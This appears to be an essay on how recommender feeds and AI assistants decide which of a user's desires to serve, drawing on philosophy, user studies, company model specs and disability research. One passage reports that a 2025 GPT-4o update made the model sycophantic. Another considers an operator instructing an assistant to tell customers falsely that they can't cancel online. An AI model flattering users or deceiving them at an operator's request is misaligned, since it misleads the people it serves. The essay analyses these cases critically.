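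Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds can't identify users' second-order desires from the behaviour they record. Twelve seconds spent on a video look the same in the data whether a user wants more like it, thinks it was a waste of time or has turned away to talk to her spouse. Brown concludes that feeds built on clicks, likes and viewing time work against users' second-order desires by design.

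That is convincing for clicks and viewing time, but Brown also cites an experiment in which behaviour was much more informative. Researchers let people set limits on their screen time that they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Setting a limit is good evidence that someone wants to be less drawn to her phone, and a system could learn from such actions if it had access to them. Its designer would still have to assume that the limit she set on Sunday should take priority over her desire to break it on Wednesday.

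A care robot that ignored every desire a person would rather not have would leave a patient in great pain to suffer. She intensely wants the pain to stop and, as Parfit points out, would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. Frankfurt's account can avoid this result, because wishing a desire had never arisen is different from refusing to act on it. The patient wishes she didn't need relief, but relief is still a high priority for her.

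The system must also decide which level of desire to stop at. A woman may want a cigarette, want not to want it, and want to be less hard on herself about smoking. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Frankfurt argues that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment settles the matter at every higher level. This helps with people who have made up their minds, but many people who ask software for help haven't.

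The philosopher Scanlon mentions that a desire can also belong to someone because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. If a woman has arranged her weekends and friendships around her allotment, the desire to garden is surely hers, even if she has never thought about whether she wants to have it. An assistant with access to her calendar and messages could find evidence of this without asking her to reflect. It would have to be careful with this evidence, because a heavy smoker also arranges her day around cigarettes.

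### What she would want if she knew more

People can endorse a desire because of a mistake. A man might want to become keener on running marathons because he doesn't know he has a weak heart. Informed-desire theories are meant to correct for this by using the desires he would have if he knew the facts.

The best-known version comes from *Facts and Values* (Railton, 2003; first published in 1986) and related work. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises it as the view that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her, as she actually is, to desire it. Someone who had learned advanced mathematics might want to work on a difficult theorem, but that would be no use to a person who left school at fourteen. Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want for the uninformed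 one, rather than for itself.

A designer can't ask this informed version of the person what it wants, and so would have to guess. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theory doesn't settle what counts as full information. A vivid film of a slaughterhouse may put someone off meat for life. To decide whether the film informed her or merely upset her, the designer needs a view about which influences improve a person's judgement, and her preferences don't supply one. The paper makes the same objection to economists who exclude choices influenced by addiction or bias.

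### The considered choice

In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest target. They write D for the choice a person actually makes and D* for the one she would make if she understood the situation, had all the information she could feasibly get at the time and thought it through carefully. The error is the difference between them:

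ε = D − D*

Ludwig and colleagues call D* the choice at "reflective equilibrium", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for considered moral judgements. Reaching D* doesn't require her to foresee the future, so a decision can meet this standard and still turn out badly. She also doesn't need to do all the thinking herself, as long as she ends up with the choice she would have reached by doing so.

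They use these definitions to show what familiar approaches assume. A nudge, such as a new default, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, but leaves them free to choose otherwise.

| Approach | Assumption about ε |
|---|---|
| Respecting revealed preferences | It is zero, or too small to justify stepping in |
| Nudging | It has the same sign for everyone, or at least a large average in a known direction |
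| Traditional recommender systems | It averages zero once the system accounts for the person and the situation |

Suppose three employees each put 3% of their pay into a pension. On careful thought, one would save 10%, one would save 6%, and one, who is about to be evicted, would save nothing. Their employer changes the default to 6% and all three go along with it:

| Employee | D | D* | ε before | ε after the nudge |
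|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no other savings | 3% | 10% | −7 | −4 |
| Has some savings | 3% | 6% | −3 | 0 |
| Is about to be evicted | 3% | 0% | +3 | +6 |

Ignoring signs, the errors total 13 points before the nudge and 10 after it, so the nudge helps overall but hurts the employee who can least afford it. An employer who relied on revealed preferences would leave all three employees at 3%. A recommender would also suggest 3%, because that is what similar people chose.

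Economists have good evidence that some choices are errors. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, failures to appear fell by seven percentage points. At least some of the absentees had apparently not understood the form, although courts threaten arrest on the assumption that absentees want to stay away.

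Ludwig and colleagues look to Save More Tomorrow for an approach that allows for both errors and individual differences. In this scheme, employees commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. In its first trial, 286 of 315 employees accepted the offer of help from a financial consultant. Of those who met him, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% decided to start with their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. An immediate increase for everyone would have been wrong for most of them, at least by their own account. But 84% chose to save more sooner or later, so a nudge to save more would usually have been in the right direction. The consultant may also have influenced their choices.

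Ludwig and colleagues want software to act as a consultant that explains options, makes predictions and warns people about common mistakes. They had a language model rewrite the summons and two credit card offers, and the new versions look much clearer than the originals. They did not test whether people made better choices after reading the new versions.

Nobody can observe D* directly, so it is difficult to test whether a choice is at D*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users further information, arguments and ways of framing the decision. People who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change it. In one experiment, researchers asked students to imagine that their company had spent most of its research budget on a plane that radar can't detect, and that a rival had just built a better one. Asked whether to spend the last $1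 million, 85% said yes. When researchers left out the earlier spending, most students said no. The money already spent makes no difference to whether the last million is worth spending, so at least some of these answers were not considered choices.

The researchers call this test imperfect, and it is more useful for exposing errors than for confirming that a choice was carefully considered. Habit, stubbornness and ideology also make choices stable. Once Bob was a committed conspiracy theorist, he would pass easily because he would have an answer to every new fact. Thoughtful people can also fail if the extra information is a clever sales pitch. The designer therefore has to decide which arguments a sensible person should be able to resist, which is another judgement about what counts as good reasoning.

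### What people like her have learned

Nichola thinks it is unfair to expect each user to work out the good life alone. She proposes collecting ratings of engagement and regret from everyone, then giving more weight to people with more experience. Younger users would get defaults based on what similar, older users were glad to have done.

People already use this method when, for example, they ask friends with similar lives how parenthood went before deciding whether to have children. Brown notes that some decision theorists defend this as a rational way to choose. The method can also reveal options that a user has never tried and so can't regret missing.

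Randy objects that the company would nudge everyone to marry if psychologists found that married people are happier on average. In Ludwig and colleagues' terms, the method assumes that older users' errors average out and that similar people have the same D*. If 70% of similar users were glad they had moved to the countryside, a default based on their experience would be wrong for the other 30%. The company could instead tell the user the percentage and what the other 30% disliked, and let her decide.

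Similar users can also have similar limits. Suppose the last bus leaves a town at six. A woman who once wanted to go to evening classes gradually stops thinking about them. She and her neighbours rate their evenings highly and report no regrets. The social theorist Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who did not protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them to expect better.

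A system that serves adaptive preferences helps to keep people's lives limited. But people also adjust their desires sensibly, as when a man of forty gives up on playing professional football and takes up coaching. Parfit's method of comparing how glad someone would be in each alternative helps to tell these cases apart. If people in a town with late buses love their evening classes, the woman might too, and the company could ask her whether she would go if she had a lift home. Neither her current satisfaction nor her neighbours' would show whether she would enjoy the classes.

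### What an expert or a tradition recommends

Nichola's other proposal relies less on what people currently want. The system would try to reduce conditions that reliably make people miserable, such as loneliness, for everyone. Each user would also choose an expert, philosopher or religion, and the company would train that user's recommendations on texts from the chosen source. The metric would be how closely the user's circumstances match what those texts recommend.

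The first part resembles an objective list theory. People drawn to such theories often point to strange desires. Parfit borrows Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he knows he could make important discoveries in applied mathematics. If fulfilling informed desires were all that mattered, counting grass could be best for him. Those who think it isn't need a standard other than his desires.

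Randy considers this patronising, and asks why the company should trust "dead navel-gazing philosophers". His objection is serious if the company imposes the list, since a machine could make someone's life worse by pursuing items that mean nothing to her. Parfit describes a view that avoids this problem, on which knowledge, love and achievement may have little value for someone who doesn't want them, and fulfilling a desire may have little value if its object is worthless. What is good for her would then be both having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them. On this view, a system should look for worthwhile activities that a person already cares about or could come to care about, and shouldn't push poetry on someone who finds it boring.

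Nussbaum's answer is to focus on capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. A person with enough food can choose to fast, which a starving person cannot. Edelman and colleagues cite a similar formal account of AI assistance, which separates trivial benefits from real progress in a person's life plans. In the town with no late buses, a system designed this way would tell the woman about a car-sharing scheme or an online class and let her decide whether to join. It would still need a list of important capabilities, but people who disagree about how to live can agree on such a list more easily than on how everyone should spend their evenings.

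Letting users choose a tradition also makes the metric less paternalistic, though not neutral. A devout woman may want help keeping her faith's rules on most days and resent it on others, so the system can't infer from her choice of tradition how strictly she wants to follow it.

### Two attempts to serve reflective preferences

Researchers have begun to build systems that ask people to reflect and that then act on their answers. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. A user writes preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". As she scrolls, the extension asks whether particular videos fit these preferences, suggests new preferences when she dislikes something, and sometimes summarises what she has been watching.

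Compass removes videos the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she wants to see more of, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and plays and likes them. YouTube's algorithm learns from behaviour, so Compass behaves as she would if she acted on her reflective preferences. If the algorithm is slow to respond, Compass puts suitable videos directly into the feed.

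Barua and colleagues tested this with 15 people over 10 days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

| Measure | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
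| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Compass users made 73 of their 92 changes directly in the feed, without opening a separate page. Participants found the two versions about equally easy to use, though one person whose version had a separate page forgot it existed. These results are encouraging for designers who want people to keep their preferences up to date.

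The study is weaker evidence that Compass served people's considered choices. Participants mostly wrote down topics, such as "Beatles History" or "New York Restaurants", and seldom mentioned how long they watched or whether they could stop. Someone whose considered choice is to watch less could end up with a feed that is harder to leave. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The amount of unwanted content people saw did not differ significantly. The participants also came from a university population, through personal connections and word of mouth.

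In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use reflection to build a separate reward function for each person. In their first study, 21 people had to teach a language model, GPT-3.5, what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a computer-controlled farmer pick apples on a small grid where other farmers had their own orchards. Each participant judged a few examples and gave reasons. The model then listed the features that seemed to matter to her and suggested others that might, and she explained whether they did. If this changed her mind, she could revise her earlier judgements. Finally, the system asked her about the example it was least sure of.

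Participants then labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the model predicted those labels. Its accuracy averaged 68% with the reflective dialogue, compared with 59% for a version that saw examples and explanations but held no dialogue. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05).

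Participants in the farming study also differed widely over what "respect" meant. They used 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair relied on the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. Agreement was higher in the driving study, where a network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 77%. That was well above the reflective system, but the reflective system had only six examples per person. Individual dialogues therefore seem most useful when people disagree and data are scarce.

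Dialogue gave the model more information about what people thought, but it also changed what they thought, and both effects may have contributed to the gains. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions, and they labelled the test scenarios after that conversation. A model could score well partly because the conversation had led people to judge by features the model could recognise. Edelman and colleagues warn about this in long conversations with AI, where it becomes hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions she merely accepted. An independent check, such as asking participants to label the scenarios again a month later, would help to separate the two effects.

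### Is reflection more authentic than impulse?

These systems treat a person's reflective preferences as more truly hers than her other desires. Randy doubts that they are, because he thinks the random, irrational and messy side of people is what makes life worth living, and he says that sometimes people just want to indulge.

Reflection can produce desires that come from other people. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. If an assistant had asked her at twenty-two to think carefully about what she wanted, she might have said law. The poetry reader may want to like poetry only because she admires people who do. Taking longer to answer doesn't remove this kind of pressure and may increase its influence.

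Reflection can help form desires as well as uncover them. In Brown's example, the lawyer's wish to paint may take shape only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown accepts that people partly create their second-order desires in this way, but argues that how well they do this depends on how much they understand about themselves. An assistant that asks such questions therefore helps form the desires it will later serve, so it matters whether its questions are open or leading.

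Edelman and colleagues favour interviewing people to find the values behind their answers. In one study they cite, researchers asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what people would pay attention to in deciding what to say, such as whether it was kind or supportive, whereas a simple survey would have collected slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Answers had to be things people cared about for their own sake, so if the poetry reader mentioned only how well-read she would seem, the interviewer would keep asking.

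Impulses can also reveal things that people miss when they reflect. Brown gives the example of the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian and bisexual themes. A system that served only the preferences she could state might never have shown them to her. Brown suggests combining the approaches, for instance by telling a user that she often watches a certain kind of content and asking if she wants more. The system should also explain why it linked her to that content. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees posts for conservative Muslims and concludes that she must be behaving like one, when the system chose them because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslim residents.

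Wagner (2012), in *Reflectivity, Caring and Agency*, argues that second-order desires can interfere with self-control and defeat themselves. Someone who resolves never to watch another cat video may stop trying to cut down after the first lapse, when she might have kept to a limit of twenty minutes. In that case, a system that enforced the ban would serve her worse than one that allowed some videos.

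These points are good reasons not to treat a person's slower answer as her true self, but they don't show that all her desires have an equal claim. Frankfurt's test is whether she accepts a desire as her own, and she can accept an impulse. If a woman has thought about it and is happy to spend Friday nights watching cat videos, a system that serves her reflective preferences should play them.

Randy also objects that overriding what someone wants now for the sake of what she would ideally want is disrespectful. This is a strong objection to a feed that infers her ideals and silently replaces her videos, but a much weaker one when she has asked for help, as the poetry reader did. Ignoring her request would also be disrespectful, because it would give her no say over which of her own desires the feed encourages. And any feed will influence her, since it has to put something at the top of the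 screen. Lyngs and colleagues add that, according to behavioural economists, people's support for nudging depends mainly on whether they agree with the idea of a good life behind it.

Lyngs and colleagues would let users choose between versions of the executives' metrics, which leaves open who decides the options. Even with good options, a user's desires may conflict over which to choose. She might pick the regret metric on Sunday and try to switch to engagement on Wednesday night. If the switch takes effect at once, she can turn off the regret metric just when she needs it. If she can never switch, the company is holding her to one earlier choice. Delaying the switch until the next morning would let her change her mind, but not on impulse, and she could set the length of the delay herself.

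## Who decides which desires count?

A user who sets her own delay has some say over which of her desires a feed serves, but the company chose the metrics she can switch between. With an assistant, even more people make choices before she does. A designer picks the training signal, a company needs the product to earn money, another business may sell it under its own name, and the user's daughter may set it up for her.

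### Designers and their employers

Designers can change which desires count without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. This went against OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals.

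A small change in how a designer weights approval and accuracy can put users' wish for praise ahead of their wish for a sound opinion. Suppose an honest answer gets an average user approval of 0.5 and an accuracy score of 0.9, while a flattering answer gets 0.9 for approval and 0.4 for accuracy. If approval counts for 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66.

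Companies also have revenue at stake. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have and acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly commits the company to optimising for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, OpenAI has to distinguish time that benefits users from time that doesn't, which it can't do from session length alone. These are useful promises to have in writing, but outsiders can't easily check what a company rewarded in training.

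### How the companies want a request read

Both companies publish rules for working out what a user wants, a much harder task than the one Teitelman set for DWIM. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to pay attention to five things:

- Immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
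- Final goals. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point it out, though not necessarily fix it.
- Background desiderata, which are standards the user might not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the same language.
- Autonomy. Claude can object to the way a user wants something done, but should then do it her way.
- Well-being, including her long-term flourishing.

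Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values. As Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), they are care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimising harm, and being faithful to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

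The new Spec also limits what a model may do with that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but must not treat its prediction of her later view as a decision she has already made. In Ludwig and colleagues' terms, the model may tell her its estimate of D*, her considered choice, but must act on D, her actual choice.

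The same revision covers how models should use memories. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to the information it has about a user without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of her request or revealing private information. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives one of the examples. A woman who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. ChatGPT may be able to infer why she wants the change, but it must not tell her colleagues the reason.

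### When a business and its customer disagree

Many people use these models through another business's product. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them, in what it calls a chain of command. As Newsroom America describes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic calls the businesses that build these products operators. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect an operator's "reasonable product decisions without requiring justification". They also ask it to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and normally to put ethics, including honesty, ahead of being helpful to either.

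Suppose a broadband company deploys an assistant and instructs it to mention a discount before helping anyone to cancel. Late one evening a customer types, "Write a message cancelling my contract, and tell them exactly what I think of them." Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned that she wears an alarm pendant that uses her broadband to call for help if she falls. The two documents would lead to roughly this:

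| Consideration | Under Anthropic's constitution | Under OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate wish | Write a blunt message | Write a blunt message |
| Underlying goal | Make sure the message would actually end the contract | The same, by following the spirit of the request |
| Unstated standards | Leave her health out of the message | Leave it out, as private information |
| Well-being | Warn her that the pendant would stop working | Warn her, as an overlooked consequence |
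| Autonomy | Write the message if she still wants it | Write it, without treating predicted regret as her decision |
| The business's instruction | Mention the discount, as a reasonable product decision | Mention the discount, because the business ranks above her |

The assistant does almost the same thing in both columns, but the documents could lead to different behavior if the company told the assistant to say that customers can't cancel online when they can. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with, so it should refuse. The answer is less clear from OpenAI's March explanation, where truthfulness is a default that only explicit instructions can override. This instruction is explicit and comes from a party that outranks the customer. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither businesses nor users can override, would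 still forbid the lie if it broke consumer law. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise a model's objectivity, but that promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not an assistant built by a broadband company.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case would be a customer who seems confused about what her pendant does, because respecting her autonomy would conflict with protecting her well-being. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give well-being "appropriate weight", which leaves Claude to decide how much weight is appropriate.

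### Needing help and wanting it

The customer may need the pendant without wanting it, perhaps because her daughter bought it for her. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes considerate from respectful behaviour. Offering an older person a seat on a bus is considerate, but it may imply that she can't stand. Someone who takes a visually impaired man's arm without asking may be meeting a real need, but the man loses control of where he is going. On the account the paper describes, a considerate act is also respectful only if it leaves the other person room to act for themselves.

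A sensor can gather evidence that a man needs help fairly easily, for instance by timing how long he takes to button his shirt, but he may not want help even when he needs it. Suppose a care robot is 95% sure that he needs help with his buttons, but he wants it on only three mornings out of ten, when he is tired or in a hurry. By Horvitz's rule, with the numbers from the kettle example, helping is better than doing nothing only if the probability that he wants help is above 75%. If the designer mistakenly uses the 95% probability that he needs help, the robot will step in every morning, including the seven out of ten when he doesn't want it to.

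Leaving people alone can also be disrespectful. Seymour and colleagues cite the philosopher Robin Dillon, who argues that respect includes responding to people's needs and promoting their well-being. A robot that waits for a spoken request would fail a man who can't speak easily. He needs a quick way to say yes or no, such as a nod or a glance at his shirt.

People may also want help with tasks they can do themselves. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) cites research on wheelchair users who sometimes preferred a carer to do a task because using a device wasn't worth the effort. A system that helped only when someone couldn't do a task wouldn't offer help in these cases.

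### From autonomy to sovereignty

Jang and colleagues analysed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on technology and disabled people's social lives, and found that the papers often used "autonomy" to mean independence, or doing things without help. Independence has long been a goal of assistive technology. A 1988 US law defined assistive technology as tools to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities", and researchers traditionally measured success by how many tasks people could complete alone and how quickly they learned to do so.

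Jang and colleagues object that nobody is independent in this sense. A woman who travels alone in a power wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and people who maintain the chair. They think it matters more whether she chose this arrangement. They propose aiming instead for "relational sovereignty", a disabled person's recognised power to decide when to do things alone, when to do them with others, and on what terms. They want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" rather than "Can they do it?"

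Their framework has two dimensions, whether a person acts alone or with others and whether other people recognise his authority over the terms. These are four ways a man who can't lift a fork might eat lunch:

| | Alone with a robot | With another person |
|---|---|---|
| He sets the terms | He uses a feeding robot because he likes to read at lunch | He asks his brother to feed him because they enjoy talking |
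| Others set the terms | The care agency cut his carer's hours and gave him a robot | He eats when his carer's shift allows |

A designer who aims for independence would count both robot lunches as successes and both shared lunches as failures. Jang and colleagues would count the lunches in the top row as successes. They use "dependence" to mean living on terms that other people impose, so they would call the man whose agency cut his carer's hours dependent, even though he eats alone.

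Carers and relatives often decide which desires count, sometimes without intending to. In research that Jang and colleagues cite, people with intellectual disabilities gained a sense of belonging from working with personal assistants, but were vulnerable to the assistants' schedules, attitudes and possible departure. In a study of blind and sighted people who lived or worked closely together, partners worked together to make things accessible, but the blind partner could find even necessary help frustrating. An assistive system might give the disabled person more say, or give the carer another way to decide for them.

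The argument for sovereignty is convincing as a criticism of how designers measure success. The review is weaker evidence of how often people lack a say, because the researchers chose theoretically rich papers from a collection of 605 and left out purely technical ones. Sovereignty also doesn't settle conflicts between a person's own desires, such as the smoker's on Sunday and Monday. And the disabled man's authority over his own life doesn't extend to his brother, who may not want to spend every lunchtime feeding him.

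Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say how she wants to be helped. A relative who has known her for fifty years can provide good evidence of what she would want, but may also have interests of their own, such as an unbroken night's sleep. If a daughter tells a care robot that her mother would want the front door locked at night, the robot should record this as the daughter's opinion, not as her mother's preference. The robot might still lock the door, but if the mother goes to it every evening and seems distressed, a carer could check the record and see that nobody had asked her about the lock.

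### Telling an assistant about a disability

Users can influence which desires count by deciding what to tell an assistant. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six had a mobility or physical disability, five were blind or had low vision, five had a chronic illness, pain or fatigue, and three were deaf or hard of hearing. Eight reported more than one kind of disability.

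Participants tended to describe what they needed instead of naming their disability. Someone might ask for wheelchair-accessible date ideas, or for constructive rather than critical feedback. They gave a diagnosis mainly when asking medical questions or when they expected the assistant to know what it implied. This makes sense as a way to limit what the assistant infers, since naming a condition instead of asking for "no stairs" could lead it to guess what people with that condition usually want.

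Whether participants disclosed more to an assistant than to other people depended on whom they imagined they were telling. Some thought mainly of a patient listener that wouldn't judge them, and others of a company that stores data. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that found a similar contrast. In that survey, 60% of respondents said they would rather use an AI than a human to read sensitive documents, as long as the tool didn't keep the images or pass them on. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled respondents would still choose the AI.

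Memory meant the interviewees didn't have to repeat themselves, but assistants also brought information about their disabilities into conversations where it didn't belong. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, had seen an assistant add a stored fact about her typing speed to unrelated emails. OpenAI's example of the pregnant woman and her colleagues addresses this kind of leak. Interviewees wanted to control where a fact applies, where it came from, how long the assistant keeps it and who can see it. But four of the eight who discussed a switch for every message didn't want one.

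Users may not know what there is to control. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of these memories without being asked, and 35% of the users had memories that contained health information.

Twelve interviews can show the range of people's experiences but not how common each one is. Most of the participants had used assistants for more than a year, and several worked in software or assistive technology. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who need someone else to set up an assistant for them, and who have the least control over what it stores.

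### Feeling in control of a robot

If a robot acts by itself, the person it helps may stop feeling in charge. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots designed to avoid this. One robot used a motion sensor and microphone in glasses to detect when the wearer had finished chewing or talking, and only then brought the next bite. The other used a camera to look for signs of discomfort in the person's face and movements, and changed how fast and how close it brought the food.

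Neither robot took commands, but many people still felt in control. In 11 of the 15 relevant comments about the first robot, and 13 of the 15 about the second, participants linked this feeling to how the robot responded to their actions. One person with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal." But the feeling depended on accurate sensing. Another participant had to keep watching the first robot because it sometimes didn't detect that they were still chewing.

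Only 2 of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments. The others could feed themselves, so they may have cared less about control than someone who relies on the robot for every meal. Gupta and colleagues define a sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. A user can feel this control over the timing of each bite and still have no say over what is on the plate, or over whether to have a robot at all.

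It also seems to matter who programmed the robot. *Agency Dashboard for Robotic Manipulation via Vision-Language-Action Models*, a student project, summarises a study of household tasks in which fully autonomous robots reduced people's sense of control, especially when third parties had programmed them. People kept much of that sense when the robot acted alone but followed their own program, and only direct control scored higher. Both kinds of robot work unsupervised, so the difference fits Jang and colleagues' view that people care about who sets the terms on which a robot acts.

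### One thermostat and three people

Most assistive systems at home affect several people. Suppose a mother who lives with her daughter and son-in-law wants the living room at 23°C, and they both want it at 19°C. A smart thermostat that learns a single preference from whoever adjusts it most often may record 19°C as the household's preference and keep no record of the mother's.

An and colleagues suggest that assistants store individual preferences separately from the rule for reconciling them. The thermostat would record 23, 19 and 19, along with a rule for turning those numbers into one temperature. If the mother goes away for a week, the thermostat can leave out her number. If the family decides that the rule is unfair, they can change it without teaching the thermostat their preferences again.

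Separate records also help the assistant distinguish between not knowing what people want and knowing that they disagree. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask the mother if it doesn't know what she wants. If it can't tell who is in the room, it should avoid acting until it can. If it knows that people want incompatible things, more data about their preferences won't help. It could point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has already agreed.

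But every rule they might agree on has a fault:

| Rule | Temperature | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average the stated wishes | 20.3°C | It rewards exaggeration: if the mother claims to want 31°C, she gets exactly 23°C |
| Follow the majority | 19°C | The mother loses every day, however much she minds |
| Split the difference between the extremes | 21°C | One person with an unusual wish has as much influence as everyone else together |
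| Take turns | 23°C one day in three, otherwise 19°C | The mother is cold two days out of three |
| Let the account holder decide | 19°C if that is the daughter | Whoever installed the thermostat has power over the others |
| Put needs before wants | 23°C if the mother's health requires it | Someone has to judge what counts as a need |

Many families would probably put needs first and use another rule for everything else. Even then, an agreement between a daughter who owns the house and a mother who depends on her may not be entirely voluntary. It also helps to look for options outside the system. The thermostat can be set to only one temperature, but the family could set it to 19°C and buy a heater for the mother's corner of the room.

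### Should designers decide?

There is a good case for leaving many of these choices to designers. A thermostat has to start at some temperature, so somebody must choose a default. OpenAI describes its defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and argues that they let people predict what a model will do without writing their own instructions. Many users will never change the defaults. In the Compass study, people who had to open a separate page to change their preferences almost never did. Designers may also know things that users don't. Askell and colleagues point out that Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations, including new risks that no single conversation would reveal.

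OpenAI adds that greater intelligence won't remove the need for such choices, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". If a company told its model only to be helpful and safe, the model would still have to make those trade-offs, and the public would have no rule to criticise. This is a strong argument for writing the rules down, but it doesn't show that the company should write them alone.

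One argument against letting designers decide is that their authority is limited. OpenAI doesn't want its models to obey or refuse instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Designers' mistakes also reach everyone who uses the product, as happened with the GPT-4o update. And a default that suits most people can be wrong for the same minority every time. Experts in assistive technology spent decades pursuing independence for disabled people, although many of them wanted to choose for themselves when to have company and help.

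Companies can consult the public, but they usually keep control of the questions. In 2025, OpenAI showed people prompts on which they might reasonably disagree, each with four possible responses. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared the results with its Spec. This probably taught the company more than asking people to comment on the whole document would have. But OpenAI had selected the prompts and generated the responses, so a participant who cared about something else had little chance to raise it. OpenAI's staff also approve the final text of the Spec.

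Designers have the strongest claim to set a default when it does little harm and the people it affects can easily change it. Most people can live with an assistant's default tone for a week and then ask for another. But a mother in a cold living room can't change the thermostat's default temperature if only her daughter has the password.

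## Can users be shown the assumptions, and does it help?

People who live with a default can't object to assumptions they don't know about, no matter who chose it. The mother in the cold living room might accept 19°C as the result of a family vote, but object if she learned that the thermostat follows the settings of whoever adjusts it most often.

A designer can show people four things: the data a system has collected, the preferences it has inferred, the rule that leads from one to the other, and the aim it pursues. Suppose the woman who wishes she read more poetry opens a settings page to find out why her feed is full of cats:

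| What the page shows | Example | A correction she might make |
|---|---|---|
| Data | She finished 40 cat videos last week | "My son watched most of those" |
| Inferred preference | She prefers cat videos to poetry | "I'd rather have poetry" |
| Rule | Finishing a video counts as liking it | "Count what I save, not what I finish" |
| Aim | Longer visits | "Help me read more" |

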